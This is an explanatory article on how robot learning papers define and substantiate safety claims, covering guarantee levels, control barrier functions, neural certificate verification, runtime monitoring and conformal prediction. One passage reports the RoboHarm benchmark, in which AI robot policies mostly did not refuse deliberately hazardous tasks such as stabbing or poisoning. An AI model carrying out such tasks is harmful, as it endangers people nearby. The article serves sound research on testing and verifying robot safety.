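# How robot learning research reports and substantiates its safety claims

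## What does a paper claim when it calls a learned robot safe?

In robot learning, a machine gets its behaviour from data or practice instead of from rules an engineer writes by hand. Researchers apply it to arms, legged robots, drones and self-driving cars, and many of their papers describe the resulting system as safe. "Safe" has no fixed meaning in the field. Some papers base the claim on a theorem about a simplified model of the robot, and others on a few dozen laboratory runs in which nothing went wrong.

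Papers often make claims like "our arm is safe: no collisions in 20 hardware trials" (an invented example). We need to define some terms before we can judge such a claim.

The arm runs a learned policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) describes such a policy as a map from states to actions. The state covers the robot's own joints and the objects around it, and an action may be as small as one motor command. A robot can learn the map from human demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Kroemer and colleagues argue that robots need to learn because the real world varies too much for them to carry an accurate model of every object and room in advance. This variation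 also makes safety hard to establish, because no one wrote the policy by hand and so no one can read it to find out what the arm will do with a cup it has not encountered before.

A trial, also called a "rollout" or "episode", is one run of the robot from a starting condition to an end condition. In simulation, the run happens inside a physics program, where a crash damages nothing and thousands of trials are easy to run. In a hardware test, the physical arm moves, with real friction and noisy sensors, and somebody has to reset the table after each trial.

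### The parts of the claim

Any safety claim involves a system, a failure event, operating conditions, a level of assurance and some evidence. The reader has to guess most of these for the invented claim.

"Our arm" could mean the learned policy alone, or the policy combined with a speed limit in the motor controller, a safety filter (a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to failure), and a student with a hand on the emergency stop. If the student pressed the stop twice, the arm and the student together produced the accident-free record. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists "intervention authority" among the things a safety claim must define, along with the hazards and the conditions that the evidence covers.

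The failure event is the exact occurrence that counts against safety. Here it is a collision, but it is unclear whether that includes brushing the table or knocking over a glass with a spoon held in the gripper. Counting only collisions also misses other damage, such as the arm crushing an egg.

A safety claim also depends on its operating conditions, which are the tasks, objects, people, speeds and surroundings for which it is meant to hold. A claim that holds for an arm moving at a tenth of full speed over an empty bench may not hold in a kitchen with a toddler. Control engineers call this part of the claim the operational design domain. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe it as specifying the conditions and the assumptions about behaviour under which engineers can expect a system to operate safely. In aircraft collision avoidance, for instance, it limits the thrust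 and angle of attack each aircraft may use. If a pilot exceeds those limits, the guarantee no longer applies, and a crash does not contradict it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, an entry in its safety guidance, includes the conditions in its definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment." By that standard, "our arm is safe" is incomplete because it specifies neither the application nor the environment.

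The most confusion comes from how strong a promise a paper is making, because "safe" can mean at least four different strengths. It helps to ask how the claim would be affected if the robot arm later hit something under the stated conditions.

| Strength | The arm's claim in that form | If the arm hits something tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Under the stated assumptions, the arm never collides | An assumption failed, or the proof is wrong |
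| With some probability | In a new trial of the same kind, the chance of a collision is at most 5% | The claim may still be true |
| On average | Over many trials, collisions average at most 0.05 per trial | The claim may still be true |
| Observed so far | The arm did not collide in these 20 trials | The claim stays true whatever happens |

The first part of the invented claim ("is safe") belongs in the first row, and the second part ("in 20 trials") belongs in the last. The evidence supports only the second part, because a robot can complete 20 trials without a collision even if its collision rate is well above zero.

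### How strong a promise the method makes

Robotics has a standard scale for the first three rows. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review meant to give control engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers a shared vocabulary, distinguishes three levels of safety. All three use a constraint function c, which takes the robot's state, its input and any random disturbance and returns a number, where zero or below is acceptable. For the arm, c could be 2 centimetres minus the gripper's distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive when the gripper is closer than 2 centimetres.

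At Level I, the method encourages the robot to satisfy the constraint. Usually, it lets c exceed zero by some slack and adds a penalty for that slack to the quantity the robot minimises. The penalty discourages the robot from coming too close, but the robot may still do so when the gain on the task outweighs the penalty. Brunke and colleagues also include at this level methods that keep only the expected total of c over a run at or below a threshold d, or E[Σc] ≤ d.

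Level II requires the constraint to hold with at least a stated probability p, written Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p. Level III requires c ≤ 0 for every constraint at every time step, which is the Level II formula with p set to 1. As written, the Level II probability applies to each time step, not to the whole run. If a run has 1,000 steps and the arm keeps its distance with probability 99.9% at each step, independently of the others, only about 37% of runs would be free of violations.

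Safety "on average" belongs at the bottom of the scale, next to mere encouragement, because individual runs can still far exceed the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition, which is standard in its field, and states that the constraint limits expected accumulated cost and is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d." If the limit is 1 unit of cost per run, forty-nine runs with no cost and one run with a cost of 50 meet it. The paper also proves that, with high probability, the average cost stays within its limit for every policy the method selects. That probability is over the randomness of learning and of model sampling, so the theorem does not imply that each run is very probably safe. The experiments estimate the true expectation with a mean over a finite number of evaluation runs, as any experiment must.

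Brunke and colleagues add that one system often mixes levels. Limits on motor commands are typically hard, while limits on where the robot is allowed to go may be soft. So a paper can contain a Level III guarantee about motor commands but at most a Level I claim about avoiding collisions with people.

The levels on this scale describe what a method is designed to ensure, so the fourth row of the table, "no collisions in 20 trials", does not fit on it. That row is a report of what happened, and classifying it requires a second question, about evidence.

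### What stands behind the promise

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on robots that handle objects over many steps. It sorts papers by the strongest safety statement that each paper's own analysis or testing directly supports.

Formal evidence derives a definite conclusion from explicit assumptions, for example by proving a theorem or logically checking a plan. Its weakness is what Kim and colleagues call the abstraction gap, the difference between the model used in the proof and the real robot and its surroundings. A proof that the arm clears a box gives little assurance if the camera's estimate of the box's position is off by 3 centimetres.

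Statistical evidence supports a claim about probability, such as a bound on the chance of failure. It also depends on assumptions, above all that future cases resemble those in the data. A bound that researchers calibrated on mugs may not hold for wine glasses, even if both stand on a table.

Empirical evidence is observed behaviour in simulations, benchmarks or case studies, with no proof or probability bound attached. Kim and colleagues say it gives practical insight into how a system behaves but warn that it offers no guarantees about new settings or rare cases. The invented claim rests on this kind of evidence, as does much of the published work. For methods that act while the robot is already moving, such as monitoring, recovery and force control, Kim and colleagues find that the vast majority of the literature offers empirical evidence from tested conditions, and only a few methods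 offer narrow formal results.

This ranking of evidence is only approximate. Kim and colleagues call formal guarantees the strongest *local* claims. A theorem about a simplified arm may be weaker evidence of safety on a factory floor than a long, carefully counted record of the real arm working there. Evidence also applies only to the particular thing examined. Formal verification of a plan ("pick up the cup, then open the drawer") does not establish that the gripper will close on the cup with a tolerable force.

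The abstract of *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how the classes combine. The paper presents a safeguard for robot arms that finds a safe region around the arm's current joint positions and masks out any policy action that would leave it. It claims "formal probabilistic guarantees" of collision avoidance. Under Kim and colleagues' criteria, this is statistical evidence despite the word "formal", because the conclusion is a probability. As empirical evidence, the paper reports that tests on two robots and three policies, in simulation and on hardware, corroborate the guarantee. It also reports that the safeguard reduces performance less than half as much as the best existing one. That result matters to anyone using the safeguard, but it concerns usefulness and isn't evidence of safety.

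Because usefulness and safety are often confused, Kim and colleagues limit the term "safety" in two ways. One is to distinguish it from robustness. A policy is robust if it keeps working when the light changes or somebody nudges the table. This shows that the robot can do its task under those conditions, but it counts as safety evidence only if the disturbance or the measurement is explicitly linked to a hazard, such as a collision, excessive force or a failed recovery.

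Safety is also distinct from task success. A robot can complete its task after unstable grasps, excessive forces and near misses, none of which appear in a score that records only the final state. It can also fail safely, by detecting a risk early and stopping while the situation is still recoverable. Several standard manipulation benchmarks, including CALVIN, LIBERO and FurnitureBench, mainly score success or completion, so a 95% success rate on one of them provides very little information about harm.

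Developers sometimes list safety separately from dexterity and reliability when they announce a model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model (a large model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions) as "enhancing dexterity, reliability, and safety". Each of these three gains needs its own measurements.

### Two fields, one word

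Part of the confusion is historical. Control theory and machine learning each arrived at "safe" on their own, and meant different things by it.

Control theory's idea of safety comes from a result about differential equations. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when the solutions of an equation stay inside a given region, in a paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English as *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) restates the result in modern terms, using a function h that is positive inside the region, zero on its edge and negative outside. If the edge is smooth, a system that starts inside never leaves if and only if h is not decreasing at any point on the edge, which means that the system's motion there must point inwards or along the edge.

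Ames and colleagues trace the term "safety" to computer science, where Leslie Lamport in 1977 distinguished two properties of a program: safety, meaning that bad things do not happen, and liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. In Lamport's sense, staying inside a region is a safety property and reaching a target is a liveness property. By their account, control theory had long given far more attention to liveness, and control barrier functions, which extend Nagumo's condition from the edge of a region to the whole region, were meant to correct this. In this tradition, a system is safe only with respect to a set of states and for a given model of its motion.

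Machine learning research has no single definition of safety. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined their subject as learning policies that maximise expected return where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints." Because of the "and/or", work that aims only for reasonable performance also qualifies. They note that risk in this literature is not necessarily physical, and that in many works it means that returns vary, so even the best policy sometimes does badly. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list five definitions of safety. One requires that the agent never enter a state that humans have labelled unsafe, another that it act in accordance with human desires, and another that it be able to get back from any state it visits, so that its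 errors are reversible. A robot could meet one definition and fail another, for example by breaking nothing but doing something nobody wanted.

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* in 2019 to standardise testing of agents that should respect safety constraints while they train in simulation. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain that methods had been hard to compare because papers used different environments and evaluation procedures. Each of the suite's 18 main environments gives a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's task performance, whether it meets the cost limit, and the average cost over all of training, because harm done during training also matters.

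Their results justified scoring safety separately from reward, because algorithms that pursued reward alone did not become safe by learning to do the task well. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method from Achiam's earlier work that was designed to respect constraints, did surprisingly poorly against simpler methods that adjust a penalty during training. On such a benchmark, however, "safer" only means a lower accumulated cost than a rival algorithm in the same simulated environments, so it doesn't support any claim about a physical machine. Gu and colleagues observed that most applications of reinforcement learning were still only simulations that did not take safety into account.

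By 2021, control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers were publishing on the same robots. Brunke and colleagues describe control theory as model-driven, with guarantees for known operating conditions, and reinforcement learning as a data-driven approach that adapts to new situations but gives up guarantees. By their count, the number of papers on safe reinforcement learning grew from tens to over a thousand within a few years. They thought combining the approaches was promising, but cautioned that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that researchers put into the problem. This applies to every later hybrid, although learning can make the assumptions harder to see.

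Both traditions assumed that the robot's *task* was harmless and that the danger lay in how the robot carried it out. That assumption fails when a language model lets a robot take instructions in plain English, because the robot can do harm by following them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) write in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that robot safety research had until recently been mostly about avoiding collisions and reducing hazards in the robot's immediate vicinity. They use the term "semantic safety" for respecting common-sense constraints that nobody can list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Their ASIMOV benchmark gives a model scenes and instructions and tests whether it recognises the undesirable ones. The best result was 84.3% agreement with the benchmark's labels.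 This score measures only judgement, so a robot with a high score could still cause harm by handling objects badly.

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a later test with physical robots, the RoboHarm benchmark, which the group Robocurve published in September 2026. Robocurve gave three AI policies control of two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials it recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. A policy that doesn't refuse a harmful task may still be too clumsy to complete it. But the invented claim leaves out refusals altogether, so an arm could meet it by serving the peanuts in all 20 of its trials without a collision.

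## What does a mathematical proof of safety cover?

A claim that a robot will never collide needs a proof, because no number of trials can establish "never". Taekyung Kim (2026) points out in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next one, and that demonstrations typically rely on ten to a hundred trials. Such proofs exist for robots, but their value depends heavily on whether anyone has checked their assumptions against the actual machine.

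### Staying inside a set

Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s². It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. Stopping from speed v with deceleration u takes a distance of v²/(2u), which here is 2 m, twice the distance to the wall. Even at full braking, the robot will reach the wall in about 0.6 seconds, still moving at about 1.4 m/s.

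A safe state must therefore be one from which the robot can avoid collisions forever, not just one in which it isn't currently colliding. Control engineers express this using forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if every run that starts in the set stays in it forever. A set is safe if it contains no collisions and some controller can make it forward invariant. For the braking robot, the largest safe set consists of the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2u). At 1 m from the wall, the robot can approach at no more than about 1.4 m/s.

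A control barrier function (CBF) turns this into a test that a computer can run many times a second. As in Nagumo's theorem, the function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For the braking robot, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, or in other words the spare distance. The CBF condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh for some positive number γ. The spare distance may then shrink, but only at a rate proportional to how much of it remains. When none remains it may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

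h counts as a CBF only if, at every state in the set, the robot has at least one action within its physical limits that meets the condition. The braking robot satisfies this requirement. If it approaches the wall at speed v and brakes at u, then dh/dt = −v(1 − u/u_max), where u_max is the hardest it can brake. Full braking makes this zero, which meets the condition wherever h is zero or more. By the theorem, the robot will then never hit the wall under any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks an action meeting the condition.

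A safety filter applies the theorem to a policy that nobody has proved safe. At each moment the policy proposes an action, and the filter searches for the closest action that meets the CBF condition. Suppose γ is 1 and the policy proposes coasting at 2 m/s. At 5 m from the wall, the spare distance is 3 m, coasting meets the condition, and the filter changes nothing. At 3 m, the spare distance is 1 m, and the filter replaces coasting with braking at 0.5 m/s². If the robot is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 2 m from the wall, the filter brakes fully. A larger γ would let the robot approach faster and brake later. Filters appeal to people who train policies by reinforcement learning because they work even if nobody understands the policy.

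School physics is enough to work out the safe set for a robot and a wall. For more complicated machines, engineers can compute it with reachability analysis. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes the computation as a game between the controller and a disturbance, which stands for wind, modelling errors and anything else the equations leave out. The disturbance takes the worst values for the robot within assumed bounds. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure under any disturbance within those bounds, and the action to take at the edge of that set. Elsewhere in the set, the learned policy can take any action.

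Computing a safe set on a grid takes far more computation as the number of state variables grows. The braking robot has two, distance and speed, so a grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 points. With six state variables, the grid would have a trillion. A neural network can be trained to approximate the safe set instead, but it will be slightly wrong in places, so its output needs a separate check before it can be treated as safe. For example, if the network classes the braking robot as safe at 1.9 m and 2 m/s, the robot will hit the wall at about 0.4 m/s.

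### Assuming the conclusion

Kim argues that many papers skip the check that a suitable action always exists, and illustrates the problem with a deliberately empty theorem. It assumes that some controller keeps the robot inside a set, and concludes that the set is forward invariant under that controller. These are the same statement, so the proof is immediate. Kim applies the theorem to a robot that is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light. No brakes could stop that robot in time, but a paper could still call it safe by assuming that a safe controller exists.

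Real papers do this less visibly, by treating a candidate CBF as a valid one. A candidate is any smooth function that is negative wherever the robot would violate the safety constraint. A common choice is the squared distance to an obstacle's centre minus its squared radius. A candidate is valid only if the robot has an admissible action at every state in the set, under its true limits. For the braking robot, distance to the wall is a candidate but not a valid CBF, because it is positive at 1 m and 2 m/s, where a crash is already certain. Its rate of change is the robot's velocity, which the brakes cannot change instantly, so the basic condition does not constrain the brakes. Braking appears in the formula only after the distance is differentiated twice. This number of differentiations is called the relative degree, and extended conditions exist for cases where it is above one. Assuming unlimited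 brakes can also make an invalid candidate pass on paper, but the controller will then command forces that the motors can't produce.

Kim next criticises methods that penalise violations of the barrier condition, either by subtracting reward when a policy in training violates it or by adding the violation to a cost that the controller minimises. Kim calls these methods "safety-informed". They belong at Level I of the scale that Brunke, Greeff and colleagues drew up, because the robot can still trade safety for speed. A hard constraint prevents this trade-off, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds if the filter reaches a state in which no action satisfies the constraint.

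The last part of the critique concerns the robots people choose for demonstrations. Some systems are passively safe, meaning they stay safe if they receive no command. Software for robot arms often treats the arm as moving at exactly the joint velocity it receives, while a fast low-level controller handles the motors. In that model the arm can stop instantly, so almost any avoidance rule will work among fixed obstacles. Kim describes a paper that states its theorem for machines with inertia, picks a distance-based candidate, runs a filter, and tests it on a robot modelled as able to stop instantly. Even if the experiment goes perfectly, it does not test the difficult part of the claim.

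Kim compared the two kinds of system in simulation, running 100 randomised trials of each configuration in a 10 m square with ten round obstacles. A point robot that could change velocity instantly never collided, and neither did a three-joint arm modelled the same way. This was true with a CBF filter at every setting Kim tried, and also with a naive rule that only required the robot's predicted next position to be free of obstacles.

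Kim then gave the point robot inertia and limited its acceleration to 5 m/s². The table lists the share of trials that ended in a collision. The gain corresponds to γ above, so a higher gain lets the robot brake later.

| Method | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 87% | 93% | 88% |
| CBF filter, gain 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CBF filter, gain 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
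| CBF filter, gain 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
| CBF filter, gain 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

The naive rule looked two time steps (0.02 seconds) ahead, but this robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, so the rule detected problems too late. The CBF results are more troubling for a reader of papers, because "we used a CBF safety filter" would describe every CBF row. All of them used the same type of filter on the same robot, yet changing only a tuning parameter raised the collision rate at 3 m/s from zero to 82%. The software would not necessarily have raised an alarm either, since the filter ran out of admissible actions in at most 8% of the trials in any configuration. Kim also cautions that although a collision proves a setting invalid for the tested conditions, 100 trials without one do not prove it valid.

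A second simulation tested penalties on a robot that had to cross a crowd of moving obstacles. Kim trained one policy with an ordinary reward and another with an added penalty for violating a barrier condition, then ran each with and without a filter for 500 episodes per setting. With 20 obstacles and no filter, the ordinary policy collided in 19.4% of episodes and the penalised one in 15.6%. With the filter, the rates fell to 10.8% and 9.8%, so the filter helped more than the penalty, but using both did not eliminate collisions. This robot, too, could change velocity instantly, but stopping does not help much when the obstacles move, and Kim notes that constraints from several obstacles at once can be impossible to satisfy together.

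Kim says the gap between theorem and check recurs but does not count how many papers have it, so how common it is remains an open question. The critique does show that the mistake is easy to make and can have severe consequences.

### What a conditional theorem is good for

One reply is that every theorem has conditions, which are useful if someone states and checks them. Kim objects to using the CBF theorem without verifying its hypotheses, not to the theorem itself.

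The braking robot shows why a conditional guarantee can be more useful than a good record. Its guarantee depends on the brakes delivering 1 m/s², which an engineer can measure. If a wet floor halves the braking to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 2 m/s doubles to 4 m, and the engineer knows exactly how the safe set has to change. The engineer could not learn this from twenty collision-free runs on a dry floor. Nobody can directly test whether the robot will ever crash, but the theorem reduces that question to assumptions about brakes, sensors and delays, which people can often test one by one.

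The same reply partly answers the complaint about passively safe systems. If a slow arm can stop within a few millimetres and nothing around it moves, its safety is real, though trivial, and can't support a safety claim about a drone.

Kim advises stating the conditions on which a safety guarantee depends. A paper should specify the safe set, the states for which it claims safety, and whether the guarantee holds continuously or only when the controller updates. It should call an unverified function a candidate and not invoke the theorem for it. It should also show, by argument or computation, that an admissible action exists in every state in the claimed region. If that fails, the authors can often narrow the claim until it holds. The braking robot, for example, can be guaranteed safe only below a speed limit that depends on its distance to the wall.

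### Between two updates

Even with a valid CBF, the proof assumes that the filter recalculates its action continuously, which no physical robot does. A real filter reads the sensors, computes an action, holds it for a short interval and repeats. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, point out that the check covers only the first instant of each interval. Their quadrotor experiments used an interval of 0.167 seconds, in which the braking robot would travel 33 cm at 2 m/s.

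Short intervals make the error small in most states, and many filters built this way have worked well on real robots, according to the paper. But in some states the control input briefly has no influence on dh/dt, and any command passes the filter. The safe set in the experiment included such states. The filter was supposed to stop a 33-gram quadrotor from sinking to the floor, and the safe set was an ellipse with height on one axis and vertical speed on the other. Whenever the vertical speed is zero, a change in thrust has no immediate effect on h. The filter then lets the policy's command through, and the robot holds that command until the next update, by which time the robot may have left the set.

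The policy's output was a steady thrust 5% below the level needed to hover. With a standard CBF filter, the commanded thrust flickered between 14% below that level and 37% above it, and the quadrotor still left its safe set. The same happened in simulation, even though the filter updated every millisecond.

The paper tests three repairs. The first steers the filter towards a known safe backup controller near the problem states, which requires having such a controller. The second rotates the safe set so that the policy is harmless where the filter is inactive, but the rotated set needs a new proof that it is valid. Both kept the real quadrotor inside the safe set. The third replaces the ellipse with a smaller, straight-edged set that excludes a large part of the original. The quadrotor briefly crossed those edges but stayed within the original ellipse.

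The quadrotor's filter was inactive because of a wrong assumption about relative degree. The standard condition requires the input to affect dh/dt everywhere in the region. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) shows that this assumption must fail for a large class of systems. If the input acts on the state in the same way everywhere, and a single smooth function describes a closed and bounded safe set, then there are always states in which the filter is inactive. Many physical systems meet the first condition, and bounded safe sets are very common in this field. The paper's remedy is to use two or more barrier functions that are never inactive in the same state.

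The paper also calculates how often a filter must update for the guarantee to hold. Between updates, the state can move by at most (F/L)(e^(LΔt) − 1), where Δt is the interval, F is the fastest the state can change, and L measures how sharply the dynamics vary from one state to the next. The designer shrinks the safe set enough to absorb this movement. In simulation, the method worked at 10,000 updates a second. At 100, the shrunken sets left the filter with no admissible action, so the guarantee no longer held. The paper reports that when the simulation was run at this lower rate without shrinking the sets, the behaviour was much the same.

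In a later flight test at 60 updates a second, a quadrotor stayed inside its safe set with two barrier functions and left it with one. This result is encouraging, but it is empirical. A reader who sees a theorem and a successful flight in the same paper could easily assume that the theorem explains the flight.

### When the certificate is a neural network

Researchers can choose a barrier function by hand, but for complicated systems they increasingly train a neural network to serve as one, often together with the policy. The training loss has a term for each condition the function must meet: it must be zero or more at starting states, be negative at unsafe states, and obey the rate condition in between. Training reduces violations at the states it samples, but a proof requires that there be none at any state, including those far from every sample.

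*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) evaluated both the policies and the barrier functions that an existing method, SABLAS, had trained together in simulation. One policy steered a ship on a river among 32 other ships. It avoided unsafe states close to 100% of the time, but its barrier function, the certificate meant to prove it safe, scored significantly lower on the conditions required for a proof. A policy can therefore behave safely even when its certificate is faulty.

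In their other benchmark, a delivery drone flies among 1,024 others. Before retraining, the drone was out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time and inside its supposedly invariant set 87.03% of the time, but the rate condition held only 45.38% of the time. Yu and colleagues collected the states where something went wrong and retrained both networks on them. With their best-scoring monitor for the policy, the safety rate rose to 99.13%, averaged over 50 runs, and the rate condition held about 91% of the time. Retraining on unsafe states alone, without using the certificate, raised the safety rate to only 96.61%. The flawed certificate was therefore useful for finding training data. The result is still not a proof, and Yu and colleagues say that their repair does not guarantee correctness.

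A proof requires checking the network at every state, which is possible for networks of modest size. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this for ReLU networks, a common type that divides its input space into regions and is a linear function within each one. The edge of the claimed safe set passes through a limited number of these regions. The paper's program finds one of them, moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has found them all, and tests in each whether the system's motion ever points out of the set, which would make the certificate false.

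Of the 24 certificates tested, 17 were valid and seven were not. An earlier method could verify only five of the 24, and on the others it gave no answer or ran out of memory. Seven failures are a good reason not to trust a trained certificate without checking it, but the sample is too small and too particular to estimate a failure rate for the field. The test systems were mathematical benchmarks with two to six state variables, not robots. Checking a 24-neuron network for a six-variable system took about 8,000 times as long as checking a 32-neuron network for a two-variable system.

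*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by enclosing the network, its slope and the system's dynamics between linear upper and lower bounds, which are quick to compute. If even the pessimistic bound satisfies the CBF condition throughout a region, so does the network. If the optimistic bound fails, the program has found a counterexample. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the region in two and checks each half. The method certified all six of its benchmark networks. An older solver took over ten minutes on a network that the new method checked in under two seconds, and the older solver ran out of time on two others. The hardest case still took the new method 36 minutes and required about three million regions.

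Both methods need equations for the system, and the proof applies only to those equations. Yu and colleagues worked without such equations, so they could find and repair violations but not rule them out. Better verification will catch a false certificate but not an error in the equations, such as a gripper that is heavier than modeled.

### Checking while the robot moves

Checking every state in advance is also wasteful, because a robot visits very few of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes checking the certificate during operation, and only for states the robot could soon reach. At each observation, a monitor computes a region guaranteed to contain the robot's path over a short horizon, such as the time a vehicle needs to stop. A verifier then tests the certificate throughout that region. If the test fails, the monitor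 raises a warning, and a fail-safe can take over before the robot leaves the certified part of the space.

This monitor's theorem also has conditions. The predicted region must contain the robot's path, the verifier must be correct, and the computation must finish before the next observation arrives. The fail-safe must also work, which is a separate claim. The advantage is that these conditions concern only the next second or so of motion, and predicting that far is much easier than describing everything the robot might ever do.

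A certificate can also pass every check but rest on a model that doesn't match the robot. Fisac and colleagues addressed this by monitoring the model. Any guarantee from reachability analysis depends on the assumed bounds on the disturbance. Generous bounds shrink the safe set and leave the robot little room to learn, but if the bounds are too tight, the real disturbance can exceed them and the guarantee no longer applies. Their system therefore estimates the disturbance from flight data, using a statistical model that also quantifies the uncertainty of each estimate, and updates the bounds to match. It overrides the learned policy when the robot reaches the edge of the safe set or when new observations make the model look unreliable.

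The researchers tested the method on a quadrotor that was learning by reinforcement learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Although the safety analysis treated the vehicle as a point mass, the quadrotor learned a suitable controller without crashing. The researchers then switched on a fan, which produced a disturbance that was absent from both the earlier flights and the model. Without online validation, the quadrotor could hit the ground even though it was following a safety policy designed to withstand disturbances. With validation, the system detected that the observations no longer fitted the model and kept the vehicle out of the region where the model was uncertain.

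Fisac and colleagues' two versions differed in whether the robot kept checking the assumptions behind its guarantee. They tested both on one small vehicle moving up and down, and they acknowledge that their reachability analysis and statistical model scale poorly to more complex machines. With the validation, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of always, because the disturbance bounds come from a statistical estimate.

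## What does a probabilistic safety guarantee promise?

A guarantee that holds "with high probability" is incomplete without specifying what is random, which may be the robot's next run, the data that a lab used to set a threshold, or both. A figure of 10% means something different in each of three common kinds of guarantee in robot learning: limits on expected cost, conformal prediction and PAC-Bayes bounds.

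### Limits on average cost

Reinforcement learning papers usually express safety limits through a constrained Markov decision process. In this model, the robot picks an action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each step brings a reward and a separate cost, as in Safety Gym. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost per run is at most a limit d.

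The expectation is an average over runs of one policy. The starting state, the policy's random choices and the world's response can all vary between runs, so a single run can far exceed the limit, as one run in fifty did in the earlier example.

Such a limit does constrain single runs, because by Markov's inequality the chance that a run's cost reaches a value a is at most d/a. If the cost counts collisions and d is 0.1, at most 10% of runs can contain a collision. Many costs are not counts, however. If the limit is an average of 10 seconds per run spent within 30 cm of a person, every run could contain 10 such seconds, or half of all runs could contain 20, without exceeding the limit.

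### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns past trials into a threshold that a new trial will exceed with at most a chosen probability. Robot planners can use it to decide how far to trust a forecast of other people's movements. Suppose an arm works beside a person, and software predicts the path of the person's hand. The lab accepts a 10% chance that the hand strays further from the prediction than the arm allows for. It then proceeds as follows:

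1. It fixes the prediction software and makes no further changes to it.
2. It runs 50 new trials, which serve as calibration data.
3. It gives each trial a score, where higher is worse. Here the score is the largest distance between the predicted and the actual hand at any moment of the trial.
4. It sorts the 50 scores from smallest to largest.
5. It multiplies 50 + 1 by 0.9 and rounds up, which gives 46. The 46th-smallest score, say 12 cm, becomes the threshold.
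6. It programs the arm to keep an extra 12 cm away from the predicted path.

The hand has at least a 90% probability of staying within 12 cm of its predicted path throughout the next trial. This probability applies to the whole trial, not to each time step, because the score is the largest error in the trial.

The proof only involves counting ranks. If the new trial is of the same kind as the 50 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five ranks, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. The argument works for any prediction software, however bad, but poor software produces a larger threshold, and the arm may have to keep so far away that it gets little done. With fewer than nine calibration trials, the rank that the rule requires doesn't exist, and the threshold is infinite.

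"Of the same kind" here means that the 51 trials are exchangeable, so that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent trials under identical conditions are exchangeable, but exchangeability fails if the earlier trials use slow-moving volunteers and the last involves someone in a hurry.

The 90% also averages over easy and hard cases. If one trial in five involves a sudden reach, the prediction could hold in every calm trial and only half of the sudden ones, and the total would still be 90%. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik et al., 2025), a paper on prediction intervals outside robotics, cites proofs that no method can fully fix this, because guaranteeing coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data, requires infinitely wide intervals.

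### One lab has one calibration set

The 90% is also an average over the calibration trials, which are random too. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the example of running the procedure twice, with new calibration data each time, and testing each result on unlimited new cases. The two success rates would differ, and only the average over many repetitions has to reach 90%, so a lab that runs the procedure once could get a rate below 90%.

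Coverage is the share of future trials that stay within a lab's threshold. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) starts from the known result that coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution when the n calibration trials are independent, their scores are continuous, and the threshold is the k-th smallest score. If scores can tie, the Beta distribution is a lower bound on coverage (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

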